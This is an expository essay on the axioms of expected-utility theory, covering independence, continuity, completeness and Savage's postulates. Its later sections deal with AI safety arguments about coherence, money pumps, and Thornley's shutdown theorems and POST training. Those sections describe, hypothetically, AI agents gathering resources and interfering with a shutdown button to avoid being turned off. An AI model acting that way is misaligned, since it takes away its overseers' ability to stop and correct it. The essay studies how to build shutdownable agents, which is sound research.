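Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated their axioms for objects they called utilities, not for lotteries. Each utility corresponds to an indifference class, the set of all lotteries that an agent finds equally good. They argued that people can combine events with probabilities, so it must also be possible to combine the utilities attached to those events in this way.

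This step has an unstated premise, that mixing two indifference classes gives the same class whichever members we pick. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $45 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, so that both belong to the same class. If we mix this class half and half with the class that contains "nothing", picking the $45 gives a 50% chance of $45, and picking the gamble gives a 25% chance of $100. The mixture of the classes is well defined only if the agent is indifferent between these two as well, which independence guarantees.

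Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to physical quantities such as mass. The total mass of two objects stays the same if we swap one for another of equal mass. Fishburn and Wakker reply that measurement has established this beyond dispute for masses, whereas much of the evidence on choices between lotteries conflicts with independence.

In Lakatos's terms, independence was a hidden lemma. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, call its discovery the "archetypical example" of exposing a hidden assumption. Jacob Marschak and John Nash both published the condition in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, but neither explained why von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book did not state it. Norman Dalkey had explained this in 1949, but few people noticed, and Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation in 1952. Von Neumann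 and Morgenstern answered in the preface to their third edition that their discussion of "natural operations" already covered the substance of the axiom.

Independence only partly fits the description of an axiom adopted because a proof needed it. It serves one identifiable step in the proof, but von Neumann and Morgenstern cannot have knowingly adopted it for that step if they had not noticed that they were assuming it. They also gave part of an argument for it, that the alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive and so cannot complement each other.

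A computer-checked proof makes such an oversight much harder. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Its code states completeness and transitivity explicitly as axioms and marks some lemmas that do not need a procedure for deciding whether two prizes are the same. Anyone who defines mixing on indifference classes in Lean must first prove that the result does not depend on which members are chosen, the step the 1944 book left out. The computer checks only that the conclusion follows from the axioms, so someone still has to judge whether the axioms are true.

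### How Samuelson came to accept independence

The economist Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic of expected-utility theory, but by 1952 he supported it. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) dates three of Samuelson's critical papers to a few weeks in April and May 1950.

Savage and Milton Friedman claimed in 1948 that expected utility follows from a weaker condition than independence, namely that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one. In their letters, Samuelson convinced Savage that the proof needs the full independence axiom, and Savage convinced Samuelson that independence is a reasonable demand on preferences, initially with an argument about bets that an agent is bound to lose.

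In one argument of this type, an agent prefers B to A, but prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. It holds a ticket for the toss between B and C, and pays a penny to exchange it for a ticket for the toss between A and C. If it then wins A, it pays another penny to swap A for B. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent ends up with what its first ticket would have given it, minus one or two pennies.

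The argument assumes that after the toss the agent still prefers B to A, as if C had never been possible. Someone who violates independence because missed chances matter to them can reject this assumption. Fishburn and Wakker report that several later theorists split independence into separate principles about choices over time, then discarded whichever seemed least tenable.

Samuelson soon found an argument he considered more convincing, after "much brooding" over the words "mutually exclusive". A right shoe makes a left shoe more valuable because a person can wear both. A lottery never delivers two prizes together, so one prize cannot raise the value of another in this way. The argument does not cover someone who values certainty itself, as many people seem to in the choices Maurice Allais presented at a conference in Paris in 1952.

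Accounts differ on what persuaded Samuelson. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog post based on Moscati's article, credits a sentence in one of Savage's letters. Savage wrote that if action I never has a better consequence than action II, and II has a better one in some possible event, then "any sane preferer would prefer II to I". If the consequences can themselves be lotteries, this principle implies independence, because two mixtures that share a third lottery differ only when that lottery is not drawn. On either account, independence gained most of its support after the theorem that needed it.

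### Continuity and the preferences it excludes

Continuity excludes agents for whom no amount of one thing can make up for any loss of another. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by the probability of survival and uses expected money only to break ties. It prefers surviving with $2 to surviving with $1, and prefers either to death. Continuity requires some lottery between $2 and death that is exactly as good as $1 for certain. No such lottery exists, because the agent finds any risk of death, however small, worse than $1 for certain, and finds $2 without that risk better.

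Such preferences are called lexicographic because they work like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. They are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence because mixing two lotteries with a third shrinks the differences in survival probability and expected money by the same factor. However, the expected value of a single utility function cannot represent them.

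Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying every condition except continuity can still be represented by expected utilities, but several may be needed, compared in order of priority. For the agent above, one measures survival and the other money. Adding continuity reduces this list to a single function.

Few people put survival strictly ahead of money, since most will cross a busy road to save a little. This shows that continuity often describes people correctly, but gives no reason to call an exception irrational. Continuity can also be defended on practical grounds, because lower priorities rarely matter. An agent who puts survival first considers expected money only when two options have exactly the same survival probability, so a theorist who ignored money would seldom predict the wrong choice. This defence justifies continuity only as a convenience, and it works only if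 the axiom has no other important consequences.

### Schmeidler's theorem

Many economists believed that continuity had no empirical content. Peter Wakker wrote in 1988 that such assumptions "merely serve to make mathematical machinery work smoothly". Khan and Uyanık (2018) quote this passage in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* and acknowledge that they cut it short. No finite number of observations can refute continuity, because it concerns what happens in the limit of infinitely many comparisons.

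In 1971 the economist David Schmeidler published a theorem, in an article of little more than a page, that made this view hard to maintain. It has four hypotheses:

- The set of options is connected. This means that it cannot be divided into two non-empty, non-overlapping sets that are both open. A set is open if each member has some surrounding region that also lies in the set, and closed if it contains all its limit points.
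- The preference relation is transitive, every option is at least as good as itself, and at least one option is strictly better than another.
- For every option, the set of options at least as good as it is closed, and so is the set of options that it is at least as good as.
- For every option, the set of strictly better options is open, and so is the set of strictly worse ones.

The conclusion is that the preference relation is complete. The proof uses the fact that, in a connected set, only the empty set and the whole set are both open and closed.

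Let *x* be better than *y*, and let *S* be the set of options that are better than *y* or worse than *x*. *S* is open because it is the union of two open sets. It already includes every option exactly as good as *y*, since these are worse than *x*, and every option exactly as good as *x*, since these are better than *y*. Adding those options would not enlarge *S*, so *S* is also closed. Since *S* contains *x*, it must contain every option.

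Suppose that *v* and *w* are incomparable. By what we have just shown, *v* is better than *y* or worse than *x*. We consider the case where *v* is better than *y*, since the other is symmetric. By the same result applied to *v* and *y*, *w* is better than *y* or worse than *v*. It is not worse than *v*, so it is better than *y*. The set of options worse than both *v* and *w* therefore contains *y*, and it is open. It is also closed, because if some option were exactly as good as *v* and no better than *w*, then *v* and *w* would be comparable. So the set must contain every option, including *v*, which is impossible because *v* is not worse than itself. Therefore no two options are incomparable.

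The theorem needs the set of options to be connected. An agent might rank nursing jobs by pay and painting jobs by pay but never compare a nursing job with a painting job. If the only options are the jobs, they form two separate groups, and the agent can satisfy all the other hypotheses. Adding every lottery between a nursing job and a painting job links the groups, and the agent can then satisfy the hypotheses only by comparing nursing jobs with painting jobs.

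Schmeidler wrote that topological conditions, unlike transitivity or completeness, have no intuitive meaning in the behavioural sciences and "are only assumed in order to utilize the mathematical tools". Conditions assumed for that reason are clearly proof-driven. He added that topological conditions may still imply something very restrictive.

With an added assumption about indifference, the same conditions also imply transitivity. Khan and Uyanık describe Samuel Eilenberg's 1941 result that continuous, complete preferences on a connected set must be transitive if the agent is never indifferent between two different options. Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1965 that transitivity still follows when indifference is allowed, provided that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is exactly as good as C.

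### Two continuity conditions that imply completeness

Schmeidler's theorem covers options of any kind. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, applies it to lotteries, where theorists usually state continuity in terms of mixtures. The theorem concerns all lotteries over a finite set of prizes. It assumes that the preference relation is transitive, that every lottery is at least as good as itself, that some lottery is strictly better than another, and that independence holds. If the relation also satisfies any two of the following conditions, it satisfies the remaining one:

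- Herstein–Milnor continuity: for any lotteries *p*, *q* and *r*, the set of numbers *a* between 0 and 1 for which the mixture *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q* is at least as good as *r* is closed.
- The Archimedean condition: if *p* is better than *q*, then for any lottery *r* some mixture *ap* + (1 − *a*)*r*, with *a* strictly between 0 and 1, is still better than *q*.
- Completeness.

Dubra's proof shows that, given independence, these two conditions on mixtures supply the closed and open sets that Schmeidler's theorem needs.

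The two conditions conflict for a job seeker who cares about pay and holidays but has no exchange rate between them. The four possible jobs combine high or low pay with long or short holidays. We can score a lottery over these jobs by its probabilities of high pay and of long holidays. The best job then scores (1, 1), the worst (0, 0), and the job with low pay and long holidays (0, 1).

Suppose the job seeker considers one lottery at least as good as another whenever neither of its scores is lower. This rule satisfies Herstein–Milnor continuity. The best job is better than the one with low pay and long holidays, because it pays more and has equally long holidays. But adding a 1% risk of the worst job lowers the best job's scores to (0.99, 0.99). Its chance of long holidays is then lower than the other job's, and the two become incomparable. Any smaller risk has the same effect, so the rule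 violates the Archimedean condition.

Suppose instead that the job seeker prefers one lottery to another exactly when both its scores are higher, and is indifferent exactly when both are equal. Small enough changes leave every strict preference in place, so the Archimedean condition holds. But a lottery that gives the best job with probability *a*, and otherwise a job with low pay and long holidays, has scores (*a*, 1). For every positive *a*, this lottery is better than the worst job. At *a* = 0, the two have the same chance of high pay, so they are incomparable. The values of *a* for which the lottery is at least as good as the worst job therefore do not include their limit, 0, and Herstein–Milnor continuity fails.

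These rules differ only when two lotteries have exactly the same score for pay or for holidays. We could not tell from observations of limited precision which rule the job seeker follows, which helps explain why theorists regard the choice between the two conditions as technical. But given the other assumptions, anyone who finds two lotteries incomparable must violate at least one of the conditions.

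McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, show that the exact wording of the Archimedean condition matters. The usual version is weaker than Dubra's because it restricts *r* to lotteries worse than *q*, and together with independence and Herstein–Milnor continuity, it does not imply completeness. One counterexample is an agent who ranks points on a plane by how far right they are, but compares only points at the same height.

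Even so, the weaker version leaves little room for incomparability. McCarthy and Mikkola prove that if A is comparable with B, and B with C, then A is comparable with C. The job seeker cannot compare low pay and long holidays with high pay and short holidays, but prefers the best job to both, which breaks this rule. Most realistic cases of incomparability also break it, since a person who cannot decide between two options can usually imagine something better than either. McCarthy and Mikkola's results also hold for infinitely many prizes.

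Galaabaatar and colleagues find that independence is also unnecessary. They assume that indifference is transitive, that strict preferences carry over to equally good options, and that some option is strictly better than another. Completeness and full transitivity then follow from Herstein–Milnor continuity (for both the options at least as good as *r* and those no better) and a version of the Archimedean condition restricted to mixtures with certain incomparable options.

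McCarthy and Mikkola regard their theorem as an impossibility result and consider several responses. Someone who doubts completeness could give up one of the continuity conditions, as most theories of incomplete preferences in effect do. McCarthy and Mikkola find the two conditions about equally plausible in the abstract, so choosing between them would require an argument about the particular application. Someone who accepts both conditions could instead use the theorem as a new argument for completeness. Both conditions are meant to ensure that no difference in value is infinitely small compared with another. But the job seeker can violate either one without believing in infinitely small differences, because tiny changes matter when two lotteries are tied on one score. The argument for completeness is therefore weak unless someone can show why a rational agent must avoid such sensitivity.

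### Savage's postulates

Savage uses seven postulates to separate what an agent believes from what it values. In plainer words, they are:

- P1: preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome in both acts does not change which act the agent prefers.
- P3: one outcome is better than another within any event that the agent considers possible if and only if it is better when the agent would receive it in every state.
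- P4: the agent's preference about which of two events to bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: some outcome is strictly better than another.
- P6: the states can be divided into events so small that changing an act on any one of them leaves a given strict preference in place.
- P7: if an act is at least as good as each outcome that a second act might bring, it is at least as good as the second act, and the same holds with "at most as good".

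P6 also serves as a continuity axiom. An agent who puts survival above everything violates it however many coin tosses we add to the states, because replacing $2 with death on any event of positive probability makes the agent prefer $1. Savage's appeal to a fair coin therefore doesn't justify all of P6, which also requires that no outcome be infinitely bad.

The sure-thing principle corresponds to independence, but Fishburn and Wakker stress that, on its own, it implies less than expected utility. Divide the states into at least three events that the agent considers possible. With completeness, transitivity and standard continuity conditions, the principle implies only that the value of an act is a sum with a separate term for each event:

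*V*(*f*) = *V*₁(*f*₁) + *V*₂(*f*₂) + … + *V*ₙ(*f*ₙ)

Here *f*₁ is the outcome of act *f* in the first event, and so on. Expected utility is the special case in which every *V* is the same utility function multiplied by the probability of the event. In general, the ranking of outcomes may differ between events, as when an agent values an umbrella in the rain but finds it a nuisance in the sun. P3 and P4 exclude such cases by requiring that outcomes keep their value from state to state.

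### Constant acts and state-dependent value

Savage compares two outcomes by comparing the constant acts that produce them in every state. This makes it hard to decide how to describe outcomes. The constant act for "having an umbrella" is easy to imagine, but the value of having one depends on the weather. Describing the outcome as "staying dry in the rain" may fix its value, but the constant act would then have to produce that outcome even on a sunny day.

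Even when P3 and P4 hold, the agent's preferences do not show that an outcome has the same value in every state. Suppose two states each have probability 0.5 and the utility function is *u* in both. The same preferences result if the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75 and utility is 2*u* in the first state and 2*u*/3 in the second. For example, an act whose outcome has *u* = 10 in the first state and *u* = 4 in the second is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 under the first description and 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 8/3 = 7 under the second. The two descriptions agree on the value of every act because 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × 2/3 both equal 0.5, so no choice among these acts could reveal which description is correct.

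Two states are too few to satisfy P6, but we can subdivide each one by the outcomes of as many coin tosses as we like without affecting the result. The same method works for any other pair of positive probabilities if we divide each state's utilities by its probability. The probability function in Savage's theorem is unique only because the theorem is restricted to representations in which utility does not vary with the state.

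The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. In his example, a man's wife is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He would rather bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him if she died.

Suppose that winning $100 adds 10 to his utility if she lives and 2 if she dies. The bet on survival is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the bet on the coin is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 3. An observer using Savage's method would conclude that he considers survival more likely than heads. To find out how much more likely, the observer could look for a random device whose bet he finds as good as the bet on survival. A device that wins with probability *t* is worth 6*t* to him, so *t* is 5/6. If all prizes lose the same fraction of their value when she dies, his bets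 satisfy P3 and P4, and the observer cannot tell from them that 5/6 is wrong.

Savage replied that an outcome should include everything that matters to the person, and that he was willing to imagine the wife dying medically and still being restored to her husband in good health. He conceded that the difficulty was serious but was prepared to live with it until someone found a better theory.

Joyce objects both to constant acts and to the offsetting acts, or "mitigators", in Fishburn's theory because they require the agent to rank prospects that it may consider impossible. A popular defence is that an agent need not actually rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be coherently extendible, which means that someone could complete them without violating the conditions that rationality does impose.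 The job seeker passes this test, because adding the scores for pay and holidays gives a complete ranking that keeps all the original preferences, as does giving pay twice the weight of holidays.

With extendibility, people no longer need opinions about impossible acts, but their preferences still don't determine a unique probability. Aumann's husband could extend his preferences by giving his wife's survival probability 1/2 and valuing $100 at 10 if she lives and 2 if she dies. Or he could give her survival probability 5/6 and value $100 at 6 either way. The two extensions agree about every possible bet, but they differ on how much he would value winning $100 in the state where she dies if, impossibly, she were alive in it. The $100 would add 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the value of an act on the first extension, and only 1/6 × 6 = 1 on the second. Savage asked Aumann in his reply to consider such cases,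 and relying on extendibility gives up the information they would provide.

The philosophers Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu reduce the need for impossible acts by changing the proof. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) shows that two constant acts are enough if the agent is not indifferent between them and the theory assigns utilities only to acts with finitely many outcomes. It also drops Savage's requirement that the events include every combination of countably many events.

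An outcome can have a utility without a constant act of its own. For example, being rescued at sea can happen only in a storm, so a constant act that yields it would require imagining a rescue in calm weather. Let the two constant outcomes have utilities 0 and 1, and suppose the agent thinks a storm has probability 0.2. Suppose also that it is indifferent between being rescued throughout the storm and receiving the better constant outcome in a part of the storm with probability 0.15 and the worse one in the rest of the storm. Rescue then has utility 0.15/0.2, or 0.75.

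Gaifman and Liu showed that Savage needed most of his constant acts only for his proof. The difference in value between the two that remain must still be the same in every state. If those two are $100 and nothing, the method again attributes to Aumann's husband a probability of 5/6.

In agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealized agents, some writers rank axioms by how they can be justified. They put conditions whose violation leads to a sure loss first, conditions that merely seem right second, and structural conditions last. Transitivity therefore ranks high, while continuity ranks low because it is hard to motivate unless one already expects agents to maximize expected utility. The rank of independence is less settled, since anyone who accepts the premise about choices after the toss in the two-pennies argument would put it at the top.

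Others worry about what the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith called an inscription error, in which a theorist builds an assumption into the description of a system and later treats its consequences as a discovery about the system. In Aumann's example, the observer makes this error by assuming that $100 is worth the same to the husband whether or not his wife survives, and then reporting 5/6 as the husband's degree of belief.

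## Completeness and the coherence arguments about AI, examined through later arguments

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted completeness even as they adopted it. They wrote in 1944 that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two options is better nor call them equally good. They thought a theory without completeness was possible, one that assigned each option several numbers instead of one, but it would have been more complicated and they did not develop it. In 1962 Aumann published a theory without the axiom, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" in utility theory. He thought the other axioms misdescribe real people but are acceptable as ideals. He found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal, because some choices are too hypothetical or too complex for a person to reach an honest verdict. He proved that an agent who satisfies the remaining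 conditions still has a utility function that gives a higher expected value to whichever lottery the agent prefers. The function also ranks pairs that the agent can't compare, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from it.

Completeness was therefore only partly adopted because a proof needed it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted it despite their doubts, and the alternative was a more complicated theory. But the theorem's conclusion also implies completeness, because it assigns each option a number and any two numbers can be compared, so no better proof could do without it. An informal argument for completeness is that an agent offered two options must end up with one of them. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, note that writers on the preferences of people and artificial agents still often assume it. AI safety theorists came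 to use it to support a prediction about how advanced systems will behave.

### From theorems to predictions about AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that self-improving AI systems would come to maximize expected utility. He tried to derive this from the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning ways for a system to lose resources without any benefit, instead of from axioms. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, that a large family of "coherence theorems" points to the same conclusion. The argument that Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others made runs roughly as follows:

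- If an agent cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility, there is some situation in which it will pursue a dominated strategy. This is a strategy that is worse than another available one in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
- Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
- Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

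Many writers then inferred that such agents would gather resources and resist shutdown, since most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and more time. Some were careful about the first premise. Katja Grace, for example, noted that an agent may never face the situations in which it would lose out.

### What the cited theorems assume

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, attacked the first premise in 2023. *There are no coherence theorems* examined the theorems that others had cited and found none that states the premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker connect axioms with utility functions, without reference to losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. Cox's theorem, which derives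 probabilities from conditions on degrees of belief, also constrains only beliefs.

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in rain and 3 in dry weather, carrying nothing is worth 0 and 6, and wearing a raincoat is worth 2 and 4. Tossing a coin between the umbrella and nothing is worth an average of 2.5 in rain and 4.5 in dry weather, so it dominates the raincoat. The raincoat also doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability of rain. The umbrella is best when that probability is above 3/8, and carrying nothing is best when it is below. In general, the theorem is roughly that an agent's policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances.

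The example starts with a number for each outcome, so it assumes the agent can already compare staying dry with having free hands. Thornley points out that the theorem makes the same assumption. Without completeness, each outcome no longer has a single utility, so the proof has no numbers from which to construct the probabilities. The theorem therefore can't show that agents with incomplete preferences pursue dominated strategies.

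Thornley finds a similar fault in Omohundro's derivation, which shows at most that an agent should avoid circular preferences. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but cannot compare A with C, has no circular preferences, yet its preferences are neither complete nor transitive.

Several readers objected in the comments under Thornley's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared its title to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting just because their assumptions don't hold for every voting method. He also found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically useful system that lacks it. Thornley replied that people may call the theorems what they like, but that the first premise of the argument is still false.

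Thornley is right about the premise. Habryka's comparison is also fair, because anyone with a separate reason to expect complete preferences can still apply the theorems. But the argument from dominated strategies was supposed to supply that reason. Another commenter thought that expected-utility maximizers might be a simple and natural type of agent that developers would probably produce whatever the theorems imply. Thornley accepted that this could well be true, but was mainly arguing in the post against the idea that an agent that starts with incomplete preferences would later complete them to avoid losses.

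### A money pump for incomplete preferences

An agent that must choose something can still have incomplete preferences. Thornley distinguishes indifference, which ends when either option is slightly improved, from what philosophers call a preferential gap, which can persist. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot makes you prefer it. You might also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer the egg.

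The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with preference gaps in 1997. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept for the same reason. It now has the egg without the dollar, even though it knew about both offers from the start.

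In the comments, Yudkowsky said that he would swap incomparable goods in whichever direction helped the money pump, and that he did not expect the agent to object, since it has no preference between them. But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept either trade. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded A for B has turned down A, so it keeps B when offered A−, which is worse than A.

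This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A, and the rule then forbade B because B is worse than A, leaving only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that giving up A could only lead to something worse, and would have kept A.

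The rule has drawbacks, and commenters raised several of them. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, and one commenter asked whether this is the best use of its memory. The rule also gradually removes some of the freedom that gaps in the agent's preferences give it. Once the agent has turned down B in favour of A, it must refuse any option worse than B, even if it had no preference between that option and A. After enough varied choices, it would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though Thornley thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

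Another problem arises when a gamble turns out badly. Suppose the agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, and wins only a small prize. If it can then exchange the prize for something better, but slightly worse than X, it should, yet the rule forbids the exchange. Thornley accepted this objection and restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

The need to know the offers in advance is harder to dismiss. Thornley argues that if an agent loses out because it didn't know what was coming, its ignorance is to blame and not its preferences. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that incomplete preferences are irrational, but it is less helpful for predicting what real AI systems will do, since they often won't know what offers are coming. Thornley later became less confident that predictions about AI should assume this knowledge, and said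 there may be reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences after all.

The rule also depends only on options the agent has already turned down. Suppose the agent can exchange A for B and then B for A+, which is better than A. The AI researcher John Wentworth had earlier proposed a rule to trade only for something strictly better than what one has. Thornley points out that this rule leaves the agent with A. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule exactly could also keep A, because it has not yet turned anything down. To prevent this, the agent must compare whole plans at the start, discard any plan that is worse than another, and keep to the one it picks. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Thornley relies on it in later work.

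### Whether missed options should matter

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to block this escape in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He assumes separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. At the second trade, the agent can get only B or A− and has no preference between them, so taking A− can't be irrational. Yet the two trades together are irrational, because they leave the agent with something worse than it had. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Here that can only be the first trade, so an agent with A must refuse to move to a choice between B and A−. He then describes a longer series of offers in which this requirement forces an agent with incomplete preferences into a loss.

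One commenter objected that the requirement treats being unable to compare two options as if it were indifference between them. If you find an apple and a banana equally good, a small risk of getting a slightly worse banana is enough to make you prefer the apple, but if you cannot compare them, that risk may not give you a preference.

Thornley replies that a prediction about AI, unlike a claim about rationality, requires that advanced agents in fact ignore the options they have passed up. This is doubtful if remembering those options protects an agent from losses and never conflicts with its preferences. An engineer can also train an agent to be resolute whether or not philosophers consider this rational.

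The two-pennies argument for independence uses a premise of the same kind as separability, that after the coin toss the agent chooses as if the prize it missed had never been possible. Anyone who rejects separability to protect incomplete preferences therefore cannot use that argument for independence either. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they depend on his defence of it. The attempt to derive expected utility from avoiding losses thus depends on a premise about how agents should treat their past, and that premise is no more obvious than the axioms it is meant to support.

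### Agents made of subagents

Wentworth had described an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such subagents would often gain by agreeing in advance to give up their vetoes. Suppose the agent will receive one of two offers tomorrow, each with probability 1/2. The first is worth 3 to one subagent and −1 to the other, and the second is worth −1 and 3. If each subagent vetoes the offer that would hurt it, the agent refuses both and neither subagent gains. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. An agent that accepts every trade with a positive total value to its subagents has complete preferences over those trades.

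Sami Petersen gave a formal answer the same year in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. In Petersen's theory the agent compares plans, adopts one only if no other is better, and then follows it as consistently as it can. Petersen proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies this way. In the example there are four plans:

| Plan | Expected gain, first subagent | Expected gain, second subagent |
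|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept either offer | 1 | 1 |
| Accept only the first offer | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second offer | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent must rule out refusing both offers, as Wentworth and Lorell said. But none of the other three plans is better than another for both subagents, so the agent can adopt any of them without first completing its preferences.

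Each of these three plans maximizes some weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. Accepting only the first offer, for example, is best if the first subagent has nine times the weight of the second. This is the complete class theorem again, with subagents in place of states of the weather. It gives some support to Charlie Steiner's comment that Thornley's agent would look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. But the agent's preferences do not determine the weights. It may choose as if it had one set of weights today and another tomorrow, or pick its plan at random, so an observer who inferred a fixed utility function from one decision could be wrong about the next. Thornley's proposal for safer AI depends on this freedom.

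### The shutdown theorems

Thornley wants to build agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. A paper by Thornley from 2024 proves that this is difficult. The first of its theorems has six conditions, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which others are available.
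- Its preferences are transitive.
- It finds a higher chance of the better of two lotteries at least as good as a lower one.
- It is indifferent to moving probability between parts of a lottery that it finds equally good.
- It chooses by predicting what it would do later and working backwards.
- It does not care whether it tampered with the button, only about the lotteries that result.

Suppose a shutdown button has a 1/2 chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, a 1/10 chance if the agent interferes to prevent this, and a 9/10 chance if the agent tries to press it. If the agent prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being shut down, it will reliably interfere, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to press the button.

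This leaves the possibility that the agent has no preference between the two prospects. Thornley and, in 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proved theorems suggesting that this will rarely happen, but the theorems assume completeness. An agent with complete preferences lacks a preference only when the two prospects are exactly equally good, so any small improvement to one of them creates a preference. An agent with a preferential gap can still lack a preference after such an improvement.

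Thorstad disputes how much the first theorem shows about danger. He argues that a request to shut down could change what an AI system prefers, just as his dog would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, and a system that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent to defying one, so the last condition fails. Thorstad adds that an AI that doesn't always do what we want is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This reply works only for systems that care enough about human wishes or about avoiding catastrophe, and Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to produce such systems. The theorem doesn't show how likely that failure is.

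### Agents trained to have gaps

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is roughly an agent's whole life up to its shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST might prefer making more paperclips to fewer in lives of the same length, but would have no preference between lives of different lengths, however many paperclips each contained. Ordinary gaps in preference are narrower, since some changes to an option create a preference. For example, Thornley has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, even if the mint has chocolate chips, but would choose pistachio if the mint contained raisins.

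*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar recommendation, based on a model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences and the person's message includes an instruction about shutdown. One of its requirements is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about other matters should not depend on each other. According to its title, AI safety also requires non-Archimedean utilities, which means giving up continuity, the axiom that the survival-first agent violates.

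Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Training for gaps then means training an agent to choose at random between lives of different lengths. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, do this with a reward that shrinks when the agent repeats itself. The agent plays many rounds in the same small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the round. For a coin of value *c*, it receives

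reward = λ^[*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*] × *c*/*m*

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *N* is how often the agent has already chosen a round of this length, *i* is the number of the current round, *k* is how many lengths are available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a round of this length. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent that chose long in the first two rounds has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses long again and by about 1.11 if it chooses short. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose between the lengths at random with equal probability and to collect as much as possible within the chosen length.

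In Thornley and colleagues' main example, a round lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button, and the agent can reach the most valuable coin only in the longer version. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing each length half the time. After about 131,000 rounds, agents with the new reward scored 0.99 on average, and agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20. They also measured usefulness, defined as the share of the available coin value that the agent collected given the length it chose. The new agents scored 0.90 and the ordinary agents 0.94.

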